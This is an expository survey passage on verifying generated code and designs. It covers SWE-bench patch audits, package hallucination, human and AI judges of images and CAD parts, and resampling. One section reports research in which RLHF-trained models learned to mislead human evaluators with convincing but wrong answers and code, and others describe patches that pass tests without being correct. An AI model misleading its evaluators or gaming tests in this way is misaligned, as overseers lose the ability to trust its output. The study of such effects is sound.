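The following Python function is supposed to calculate how much floor two rectangular rooms share, as the checker for the two-room plan did:

```python
def shared_area(a, b):
    width = min(a.right, b.right) - max(a.left, b.left)
    depth = min(a.back, b.back) - max(a.front, b.front)
    return max(0, width * depth)
```

It multiplies the width of the overlap by its depth and turns a negative result into zero. Suppose that the programmer uses the first three of these cases as tests:

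| Position of the rooms | Width | Depth | Function returns | Correct area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B starts 0.1 m inside A | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A and B share a wall | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A corridor 1 m wide separates A and B | −1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B lies 1 m to the right of A and 2 m behind it | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The function passes all three tests. In the fourth case, which nobody tested, width and depth are both negative, so their product is positive. The function returns 2 square metres of shared floor for rooms that do not touch, and a floor-plan checker that used it would reject good plans. Changing a negative width or depth to zero before multiplying fixes the error.

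A program has to meet several constraints, listed here from the easiest to the hardest to check:

- It parses. Every bracket closes and every line follows the grammar of the programming language.
- Its types agree. For example, it does not subtract one room's name from another's. A Java compiler checks this in advance, whereas Python notices only when it reaches the faulty line, unless the programmer runs a separate type checker.
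- The libraries it names exist. A look-up in a public registry settles this.
- It passes the supplied tests.
- It meets the full specification. Here, that means returning the correct area for every possible pair of rooms.

The function above meets the first four constraints but not the last. Developers can enforce grammar and some type rules while a model generates code, and for some programs a machine-checked proof can cover every input. Later sections discuss both.

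### Libraries that do not exist

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes name packages that do not exist, an error called package hallucination.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. About half the prompts were questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers identified the packages each sample needed by reading any installation commands in it and by asking the model twice, once showing it the code and once repeating the original request. They then checked every name against lists of the packages on PyPI and npm.

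The models named packages 2.23 million times, and in 19.7 per cent of cases the package did not exist. The rate was 5.2 per cent for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7 per cent for the open ones. It was 3.6 per cent for the best commercial model, GPT-4 Turbo, and 13.6 per cent for the best open model. These rates are shares of package names and don't measure how many programs would fail.

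An invented package name is only a nuisance at first, because the installation fails. It becomes a security risk when an attacker publishes a malicious package under that name. The next programmer who follows the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code, and looking the name up in the registry no longer catches the error. Attackers can often predict which names to register, because models repeat many of them. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated 500 prompts ten times each, 43 per cent of the invented names reappeared every time, although 39 per cent never reappeared.

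Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November:

| Model | Package mentions that are invented | Answers with an invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
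| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the lowest rate per answer partly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among leading ones. But the rates are no better than those of the best commercial models of 2024. The comparison is rough, because Churilov took package names from installation commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the models.

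Small open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7 per cent for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The rate would have been 32.3 per cent if the researchers had counted modules that come with Python as invented packages. Earlier versions of Churilov's study did count some correct imports as errors, because Python packages can have different names for installation and import. Programmers install "scikit-learn", for example, but import it as "sklearn". Correcting these mistakes and using the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

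All five models had 104 invented names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Only 25 of the 2,282 names in the study had appeared on a registry about six months later, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously removed malware. Coding agents that can search a registry before they answer may invent fewer names, but Churilov did not test them.

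### Plausible patches

Code that passes its tests but is wrong became a central problem in automated program repair years before language models wrote much code. A repair system receives a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It tries changes, called patches, until every test passes. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) call a patch "plausible" if it passes all the tests. Here the word refers only to test results, not to appearance as it does elsewhere in this reference. A plausible patch may be correct, but this section is about those that are wrong.

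One well-known system, GenProg, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects, but Qi and colleagues found a correct patch for only two. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches even produced the right output on the tests. Some of the test scripts had checked only whether the program ended without signalling an error, which a program can do while printing the wrong output.

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, meaning those that passed the tests, 104 were equivalent to deleting code or making the program stop early. Such a change can remove the symptom that a test detects, along with functions that no test covers. Some patches also opened new security holes. The researchers built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, at least as many as GenProg and two related systems.

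Stronger tests blocked GenProg's wrong patches but did not help it find correct ones. When Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg on those defects, it produced no patches.

### Fixes for real software projects

Language models now attempt the same task on large projects, and SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark for it. Each benchmark task gives the model a reported problem from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the project's code from before the fix. The model writes a patch without seeing the tests used to evaluate it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should now pass, and others check that existing functions still work. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of software engineers selected 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified.

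SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developers changed along with their own fix. Those tests show whether that particular fix works, but they were not designed to catch every other way of getting it wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 passing patches from three leading systems of the time. When they ran all of a project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8 per cent) failed.

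They then had a language model write new tests that would pass with the human fix and fail with the generated one, or the reverse. These tests revealed a difference in behaviour for 260 patches, or 29.6 per cent. A difference is not necessarily an error, since the human fix may contain arbitrary choices and the new test may use an input that the program need not handle. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

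From these results they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches were wrong. If all the undecided cases were wrong too, the share would be about 31 per cent.

One of the wrong patches resembles GenProg's. In a certain mode, SymPy, a Python library for algebra, rejected points with ordinary coordinates, with an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The human developer corrected the faulty check. The generated patch skipped the check in that mode, which removed the false error but also allowed points with imaginary coordinates.

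### Stronger tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to all 500 tasks. GPT-5 wrote tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. It also wrote deliberately faulty patches, and whenever one passed, it wrote another test to catch it. The researchers then ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, produced by 30 coding agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 per cent. The highest-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, and it dropped to fifth place.

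For example, in one task Django, a website framework, passes a password to a database program. The password has to be text, so the human fix converts it. Twenty-five generated patches left out the conversion but still passed, because the original test used only a text password. They fail when the password is stored as a number. This is a type error, which a checker can often find before the program runs, but here it took a suitable test to expose it.

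The figure of 19.8 per cent depends on the added tests being fair. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests and found that those for 53 tasks required some detail of the human fix that other correct patches might lack. They corrected these tests before calculating the result. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests still reject 1,683 patches, or about 15 per cent of the total. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, caution that the count still rests on the revised tests' assumptions about correct behaviour. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as errors of logic and 35 as incomplete fixes. Only 14 had mismatched types, mishandled limits or off-by-one errors.

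Passing a test is weaker evidence that code is correct if a model has already used that test to improve the code. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its patches using machine-written tests. The number of patches that passed these tests rose from 229 to 251, but the number that also passed the benchmark's hidden tests rose only from 179 to 187, so most of the apparent gain was not real.

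### Would the maintainers accept the change?

A patch can behave correctly and still be unwelcome, for instance if it is verbose or ignores a project's conventions. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers, who decide what gets merged in three projects, to review 296 patches by five AI models. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

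The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR uses this rate as the baseline, so if maintainers approve 34 per cent of a model's patches, the adjusted figure is 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, many of the rejections were for functional errors. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had more patches that passed the tests and were rejected only for quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models. METR's figure of one half includes rejections for poor quality, so it is not comparable with the 11 and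 20 per cent from the other audits, which count only wrong behaviour.

METR does not present the result as a limit on what models can do. Each model had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also remove many of the style faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Tests that reject correct code

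SWE-bench's tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the problem description, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails.

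OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks were sound, about 82 of the 500 (16 per cent) would be flawed. METR found less of a problem in its three projects, where maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

Models can pass such tests if they have memorized the human fix from their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions.

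OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. Some tests are too strict, while others are too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in a review by AI agents and a researcher.

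### Coding ability in 2026

The best models of 2026 write code that almost always runs, and they solve most benchmark tasks taken from real projects. In the CAD test described earlier, 105 of GPT-6 Astra's 106 programs ran. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score 70 per cent. The best score, 80.3 per cent, therefore includes passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. Those passes may reflect lenient tests or good guesses at unstated requirements. Even so, the improvement is far too large for such flaws to explain. The audits of wrong and unmergeable patches all used models from 2025 or earlier, so their percentages do not measure the error rates of late-2026 models.

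### How code differs from physical designs

Like the checkers for floor plans and molecules, a set of tests covers only part of what matters and can reject good work. But code is far easier to test. Yu and colleagues could run new tests on 11,041 patches, and strengthening the tests for a task cost them about $5, while testing even one predicted crystal takes laboratory work. Testing a program also runs the product itself, whereas testing a CAD file checks only a description of the product, without the wood or the milling machine.

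Some programs also have an exact specification. The correct result of `shared_area` is the area of floor inside both rooms, which a slow but reliable program could measure by dividing the floor into tiny squares and counting those in both rooms. A tester could compare the two programs on random pairs of rooms. If the wall positions are random, one pair in nine will be apart in both directions, so 40 pairs would have about a 99 per cent chance of exposing the fault.

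Fixes to large projects seldom come with such a specification. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues review, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five independent judgements on each. All five agreed on only 118, or 62 per cent. More test runs would not settle every such disagreement, because people first have to agree on what the program should do.

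## Why do human raters miss violations, and do AI judges do better?

Developers often rely on people to judge generated pictures and designs, but people can accept an output that clearly breaks a rule. The 40 volunteers who compared floor plans for Lara and colleagues found the generated plans about as realistic as real ones, although 13 per cent of the model's eight-room plans had overlapping rooms. There are at least five possible explanations, and some have better evidence than others:

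| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The picture hides the fault | Inferred from how pictures represent objects |
| People are poor at judging geometric consistency | Measured on photographs and simple computer-generated scenes |
| People look too briefly | Measured on AI-generated photographs |
| Raters answer a question about realism, not about rules | The question is on record, but its effect is inferred |
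| The model has learned to convince people | Measured on text and code, inferred for designs |

The table has no measurements of people looking at floor plans, machine parts or molecules, so applying its results to such designs requires some inference.

### What the picture leaves out

Suppose a drawing program fills room A of the two-room plan with blue and then room B with yellow. The 0.1 m strip that belongs to both rooms comes out yellow, so the viewer sees two ordinary rooms that meet at 3.9 m, with no trace of the overlap. Lara and colleagues similarly criticize Tell2Design, an earlier system that turns descriptions into floor plans, because its evaluation scored the plans as images, which in effect ignores overlaps.

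Drawing the outlines of both rooms would help only if the picture were sharp enough. At RPLAN's resolution of 7 cm per pixel, the strip is one or two pixels wide.

The missing clearance in the chair joint is even harder to see, because the seat covers the joint once the tenon is in its socket. A cutaway view would not help much. If the 900 mm chair fills a picture 1,000 pixels high, the intended gap of 0.15 mm on each side of the tenon is a sixth of a pixel wide. Dong and colleagues warn that rendered views can obscure joint types and clearances. They use line drawings that show hidden edges as dashed lines, which reveal the socket but cannot show a gap that small.

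A flat picture of a molecule may contain no information at all about its handedness. Let x and y be an atom's position on the screen and z its distance in front of it. A simple projection keeps x and y and drops z:

(x, y, z) → (x, y) and (x, y, −z) → (x, y).

Changing the sign of every z turns the molecule into its mirror image but leaves the picture the same. The signed volume from the earlier section changes sign, so a program detects the error immediately, but a person needs shading, perspective or a model that can be rotated to see it.

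These arguments show that some pictures make a fault impossible to see, but not how often raters get such pictures. Researchers could find out by giving people the same faulty designs both as flat pictures and as models they can turn and measure.

### Shadows and reflections

People may miss a fault even when a picture contains enough information to expose it. Shadows are an example, because geometry provides an exact test. In a photograph with one small light source, the straight lines joining points on objects to the matching points on their shadows must, when extended, all meet at a single point or all be parallel. Two lines fix the meeting point, and a third line that misses it proves that something is wrong. A viewer could check this with a ruler but is unlikely to manage it by eye.

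Hany Farid and Mary Bravo published experiments on such inconsistencies in 2010. According to *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, a 2017 study by the psychologists Nightingale, Wade and Watson, earlier research with simple computer-generated scenes suggested that people are poor at detecting these inconsistencies. The psychologists wanted to know whether people do better with real scenes, which have the properties human vision is used to.

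Axios' *We aren't very good at spotting fake photos* (2017) reports on two experiments in which more than 1,300 people took part. Each participant looked at ten photographs and decided whether each was original or altered. Some changes were physically plausible, such as whitened teeth or an added rubbish bin, while others were impossible, such as shadows that implied two light sources. In the first experiment, participants were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

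Discover, an American science magazine, also reports that people were only slightly better at spotting fakes when the change was physically implausible. When they did recognise a fake, they could point to the altered part only 45 per cent of the time. By the magazine's figures, people recognised the fake and located the change in about 27 per cent of cases (0.60 × 0.45).

*Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* (2019) describes seven further experiments on those two cues, in which people again had limited success telling authentic pictures from manipulated ones.

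People may miss errors in reflections partly because they pay little attention to mirrors. The Psychonomic Society's *Who is the fairest in the land?* describes two experiments in which people searched a scene for an object that changed. They took significantly longer when the change happened in a mirror, even when the object was visible only in the mirror. Painters have benefited from this kind of inattention for centuries, since viewers often overlook impossible shadows and reflections.

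The weakness is therefore well documented for photographs, but an overlap between two rooms is arguably a simpler fault, because the viewer has to notice only that two outlines cross, not work out where a light source is. These experiments make it plausible that people miss such overlaps, but do not show how often.

### From one second to unlimited time

The largest study of viewing time covers AI-generated photographs of people. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) collected about 750,000 answers from 50,444 visitors to a public website. In the main part of the study, visitors had to tell 450 generated images from 149 real photographs. They correctly identified 76 per cent of the generated images and 74 per cent of the real ones.

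After a visitor's first five images, the website chose the viewing time for each new image at random:

| Viewing time | Generated images correctly identified | Generated images on which people did worse than guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |
| Unlimited | 82% | 17% |

Because viewing times were assigned at random, the improvement must come from the extra time and not from more careful people choosing to look longer. The effect was much larger for some images, one of which went from 27 per cent correct at one second to 70 per cent at 20 seconds. But time explains only part of the problem, because with no limit, 17 per cent of the generated images still fooled most people.

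Extra viewing time helped most with what Kamali and colleagues call functional implausibilities: objects that could not work as shown, such as a guitar with slack strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Accuracy on these images improved by 18 per cent when viewing time went from one second to unlimited, compared with 11 per cent for faults of anatomy or style. Functional implausibilities are also more like the faults in generated designs than a waxy face is.

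People seem to look for faults mainly in faces and bodies, which floor plans and brackets don't have. Researchers found functional faults in 59 per cent of 218 of the harder generated images, and anatomical faults in 51 per cent. But when visitors explained why an image looked generated, 61 per cent of their comments mentioned anatomy and only 21 per cent mentioned function. The comparison is rough, because the comments covered other images too and a language model sorted them.

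Violations of physics, such as shadows in conflicting directions or a wrong reflection, were a separate category. Only 20 of the 218 images had one, and Kamali and colleagues do not report how accurately people identified those 20. Their study therefore provides little evidence of how well people spot violations of physics.

The task also differed from checking a rule, because a visitor could identify an image as generated from its glossy skin and never notice an impossible shadow. Conversely, in an earlier study of fake videos that the researchers cite, people noticed the faults but rarely took them as signs of manipulation. The images came from generators available by early 2024, so the accuracy figures may not hold for images made in late 2026.

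### The question that raters answer

Lara and colleagues asked their volunteers only about realism, so the result does not show that the volunteers looked for overlaps and missed them. Some may have noticed an overlap and still preferred that plan for its room shapes.

In *TerraVis*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026) study whether the objects in a generated image, and the way they touch and support each other, could exist in the real world, which they call world consistency. For half the images from five generators, they paid three people per image to rate it from 1 to 5 for visible violations. They then compared these ratings with automatic scores, including several from models that other researchers had trained to predict which pictures people prefer.

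The comparison uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. HPSv3, a recent preference score, had a correlation with people's consistency ratings of 0.28 on pictures of everyday scenes and 0.10 on a larger, more varied set. On the larger set, people rated FLUX.2-dev the most consistent of the five generators, while GPT Image 1.5 came first on most of the conventional scores. Fu and colleagues suspect that FLUX.2-dev did well because it often drew simpler scenes, which offer fewer chances for mistakes.

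The low correlation may mean that people care about things other than consistency when they choose a picture, or that HPSv3 predicts their choices badly. The second explanation remains possible because the raters in this study judged only consistency and never said which pictures they liked.

Even real votes can be hard to interpret. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, point out that two pictures made from the same prompt usually differ in many ways, so a voter who prefers the one with better hands may have chosen it for another reason. They therefore built each pair by taking a picture with plausible anatomy and damaging one body part, leaving the rest nearly unchanged. Eleven people screened about 25,000 candidate pairs and kept just over 10,000. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the two pictures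 in a pair score 0.98 outside the damaged region and 0.53 inside it.

The same method would work for floor plans. Researchers could show volunteers a real plan next to a copy in which one room extends 0.1 m into its neighbour. If the votes split evenly, the volunteers either did not see the overlap or did not care about it. Researchers could find out which by asking half of them to look for overlaps.

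### Models that train on approval

A model trained on human approval may learn to hide its mistakes as well as to avoid them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in 2024 in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The reward usually comes from a second model that predicts people's ratings.

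In one study, people had between three and ten minutes to judge each of a model's outputs, which were either answers to questions about a long text or solutions to programming problems. After the model was trained with RLHF, people approved of more of its outputs, but the outputs were correct no more often. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. Some of the wrong programs passed every test that the human judges had written.

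Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but the reward depended on approval, so a convincing wrong answer earned as much as a correct one. The experiment shows that the effect can occur. However, the time limit probably made it larger and the models are now old, so the percentages do not describe the models of late 2026.

This explanation does not fit the floor plans, because Lara and colleagues did not use human votes to train their model. It is more relevant to image generators, which developers often train on people's preferences.

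People can produce a similar effect by choosing among outputs. Kamali and colleagues picked their 450 generated images from more than 3,000, keeping the ones that were hardest to recognise. They later generated 482 new images from 39 of the same prompts and used every image. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise than 84 per cent of the new ones. An architect who generates 20 plans and keeps the most convincing one is also selecting for looks, and the chosen plan is as likely as any other to have a fault that doesn't show.

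### Faults that people do see

People without training do notice coarse faults in floor plans. On the realism scale that Lara and colleagues use, −1 means that the real plan won every comparison. Two early systems, from 2018 and 2019, scored −1.00. House-GAN scored −0.95, so it must have lost at least 95 per cent of its comparisons.

HouseDiffusion's score of −0.19 is harder to explain if people notice overlaps. Shao found overlapping rooms in 62.7 per cent of its plans. If every such plan had lost its comparison and the rest had won as often as they lost, the score would have been about −0.63, so most of the overlaps seem not to have lost HouseDiffusion a vote. This calculation is suggestive at best, because the volunteers saw different plans from Shao's, and the developers may have drawn those plans in a way that hid the overlaps.

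Individual ability also varies widely. In a study by Kamali and colleagues, 34 per cent of the visitors who looked at ten or more images got at least nine of their first ten right. Only about 1 per cent would do so by guessing.

Experts can find faults that people would miss in a quick look at a picture. Luthfi and colleagues found chirality errors in predicted sugars by inspecting 900 structures by hand. But none of these studies gives the same outputs to experts and lay people. Luthfi and colleagues differed from the floor-plan volunteers in their training, their tools and what they were looking for, and any of the three could explain their success. A fair comparison would give both groups the same tools and ask them to look for the same faults.

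### Do AI judges see what people see?

Many developers now use vision-language models, which take images as well as text, to screen and rank generated images. *SALART-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 such models on 950 images. Half the images (475) contained one conspicuous fault, such as an extra finger or a broken reflection. Another 356 were ordinary photographs, and the remaining 119 were generated images before the researchers edited a fault into them.

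For each faulty image, a model had to answer four multiple-choice questions: whether there is a fault, which part of the scene it affects, which box on the image contains it, and what is wrong. The table gives the results for five of the models and for three people, in per cent:

| Judge | Detects the fault | All four answers right | Finds no fault in a real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 53.3 | 50.3 |
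| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3 | 33.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 32.6 | 93.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 11.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 | 100 |
| People (average) | 100 | 100 | 99.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro found nearly every fault but also reported one in half of the real photographs. If a developer used it to screen 1,000 pictures, of which 100 had a conspicuous fault, it would flag 99 of the faulty pictures and about 447 of the other 900. Only 18 per cent of its warnings would be right. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller model, would miss 17 of the faulty pictures, but 58 per cent of its warnings would be right. Which judge is better depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with throwing away a good picture.

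GPT-5.4 has the opposite problem and almost never reports a fault. It did better on some follow-up questions than on the first one, so it may detect more faults than it reports. A different prompt might change its detection rate considerably.

A judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. In one picture of a man holding a banana, several models correctly reported a fault, but most pointed to the wrong place and none described the fault correctly. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to describe the fault in an image but left the image out, Claude Opus 4.6 chose one of the ordinary answers 68 per cent of the time instead of the option that no image was provided. GPT-5.4 always chose that option.

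The human raters' near-perfect score may not carry over to other faults, because the researchers chose faults that a person could easily see and describe. This excluded faults that people miss, so the test compares people and AI judges only where people are strong. Models released since the test may also have quite different detection rates.

### One overall rating or many small questions

How well an AI judge agrees with people depends heavily on how it is asked. Fu and colleagues tried three methods with GPT-5.5. When they asked only for a world-consistency rating from 1 to 5, it gave nearly every image a high mark, and the correlation with people's ratings was close to zero. A longer prompt that defined every type of violation raised the correlation to 0.28 on the everyday scenes.

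The third method, TerraVis itself, checks each of 18 types of violation separately. It then asks whether each violation affects something central to the picture (major) or something in the background (minor), and calculates

S = exp[−(N_major + ½ N_minor)].

An image without violations scores 1. One major violation lowers the score to 0.37, and two lower it to 0.14. This method reached a correlation of 0.44 on the everyday scenes and 0.43 on the larger set. The improvement came mainly from catching more violations, because the longer prompt had produced few false alarms but missed many violations.

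With a correlation of 0.44, TerraVis and human raters still often disagree, and either can be wrong. In one generated picture, the pages of an open book were covered in meaningless marks instead of letters, which TerraVis detected but all three human raters missed. In another, TerraVis found no problems and gave the top score, while all three raters gave the lowest because the children had distorted hands and arms. The researchers checked both pictures and concluded that TerraVis was right about the book and the raters were right about the hands.

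### Judging CAD parts

Mallis and colleagues had five researchers with experience in computer vision and CAD judge 125 generated parts. Each researcher opened the parts in FreeCAD, a design program, and decided whether each one met every requirement stated in its description. They did not know which system had made a part or how it had done in the automatic tests. By majority vote, they accepted 98 parts and rejected 27.

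Their agreement was only moderate. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of pairs of verdicts that agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The five experts had a kappa of 0.53. If their individual verdicts split in about the same proportion as the majority votes, Pₑ is 0.784² + 0.216² = 0.66, and P works out at about 0.84. Two experts would then disagree about roughly one part in six, even with the geometry open in front of them. Mallis and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of judging whether a part matches a description.

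Besides the explicit tests and the Chamfer distance, the researchers compared two picture-based scores with the majority vote. As before, guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Score | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Explicit tests (share of requirements met) | 85% |
| Vision-language model | 68% |
| Chamfer distance | 67% |
| CLIP, which compares pictures with text | 59% |

The vision-language model did no better than the Chamfer distance, which ignores the description. This may be partly because the model worked from pictures, while the experts and the explicit tests could examine the solid itself. The comparison also covers only one way of using an AI judge, and asking it about one requirement at a time might bring its judgments closer to the experts'.

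Dong and colleagues found much closer agreement for the AI judge in MUSE's function check. Four people rated outputs for 20 of the designs, and the researchers compared their average ratings with those of three models. They used Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of ratings lie on a rising straight line:

| Judge | Individual sub-criteria | Whole design |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72 | 0.84 |
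| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The correlations are higher for whole designs, probably because averaging partly cancels out the errors in individual ratings. They are also uncertain because there are only 20 designs. If each design counts as one independent observation, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.94 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.49 to 0.90 for GPT-5.5. The test therefore cannot show which judge is best, and GPT-4o's lead over the much newer GPT-5.5 may be due to chance.

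The people and the AI judges both worked from images of the designs. If a drawing makes a weak chair look sturdy, both will tend to approve it, and their shared mistake raises the correlation.

### When agreement rewards a shared blind spot

Suppose that 13 of 100 floor plans have a small overlap and that people accept all 100. An AI judge that cannot detect overlaps also accepts all 100, so it agrees with people every time. A program that measures the coordinates rejects the 13 faulty plans, so it agrees with people on only 87. A developer who chooses whichever agrees more often with people will pick the AI judge over the program.

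Agreement can also be high simply because one verdict is much more common than the other. Li and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 82 per cent of the time when judging the anatomy in generated images. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of the images were faulty. A judge that accepted all 125 CAD parts would have agreed with the experts' majority verdict on 78 per cent of them.

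The same caution applies to results that favour explicit tests. Mallis and colleagues found that their tests matched the experts' judgements better than the other scores did, but if the experts had overlooked a misplaced hole, a test that caught it would have matched them less closely. The results on the deliberately spoiled parts described earlier are better evidence for the tests, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each part before anyone judged it.

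Human raters and AI judges can both be tested on examples with deliberately added faults. Zhang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with their 119 edited pictures, although they kept only edits that a person could clearly see. For CAD, a tester could take sound designs, remove the clearance from one joint or move one hole by a millimetre, and count how many of the changes each judge finds. The test should also include the unaltered designs, because otherwise a judge that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

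## How much do checking and repair after generation help?

When a checker finds a violation in a model's output, developers can discard the output and generate another, or try to repair it.

### Discarding what fails

The simplest method is to keep generating until an output passes. Let p be the probability that an output passes, and suppose that attempts are independent. The expected number of attempts, E, counts the first one, and with probability 1 − p that attempt fails and the process starts again:

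E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

In the floor-plan test by Lara and colleagues, 26 per cent of single eight-room plans had overlapping rooms. At that rate, generating plans until one has no overlaps should take about 1.35 attempts on average (1/0.74). If only 2 per cent of outputs passed, the average would be 50.

Discarding outputs that fail a check doesn't alter the rest, so they look as realistic as before. However, the checker's mistakes make up a larger share of the accepted outputs when the generator rarely produces feasible ones. Suppose a checker passes every feasible output but also 5 per cent of the infeasible ones. If 740 of 1,000 outputs are feasible, it accepts those and 13 infeasible ones, so less than 2 per cent of the accepted outputs are infeasible. If only 20 of the 1,000 are feasible, it accepts those and 49 infeasible ones, which raises the infeasible share to 71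 per cent.

### Failures cluster on hard requests

If attempts were independent, ten plans for the same request would all have overlaps with probability 0.26¹⁰, or about one in 700,000. Lara and colleagues generated 1, 10 or 100 candidates per request and kept the one with the least overlap. The final plan therefore has an overlap only if every candidate has one:

| Candidates | Overlap rate | Rate if attempts were independent | Connection mistakes per plan |
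|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% | 1.89 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.00014% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10% | practically 0 | 0.02 |

The likely reason is that some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that the model always fails on 10 per cent of requests, fails nine times in ten on another 9 per cent, and fails once in ten on the remaining 81 per cent. The overlap rate with n candidates is then

0.10 + 0.09 · 0.9ⁿ + 0.81 · 0.1ⁿ,

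which gives 26, 13 and 10 per cent for the three cases. Other mixtures would fit too, but they all need a group of very hard requests. A request with a failure rate of 95 per cent has less than a 1 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row. To reach 10 per cent, the model must fail more than 95 per cent of the time on at least 9 per cent of requests, apart from sampling error.

In this mixture, a request that has failed ten times has only about a 2 per cent chance of success on the next attempt, so switching to a different method makes more sense than sampling an eleventh time.

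Extra candidates helped much more with connection mistakes, because the program used those mistakes to break ties between plans with equal overlap. The average error in room area, which the program did not use to choose a plan, stayed at 9 to 10 per cent.

CAD programs show the same clustering. Yan, He and colleagues (2026), in *RA-CAD*, let two text-to-CAD systems try each request up to five times and kept the first program that ran. The table gives the share of requests without a working program:

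| System and test set | One attempt | Up to five attempts | Five independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text2CAD on CadFusion's data | 58.2% | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| Text2CAD on its own data | 55.9% | 17.6% | 5.5% |
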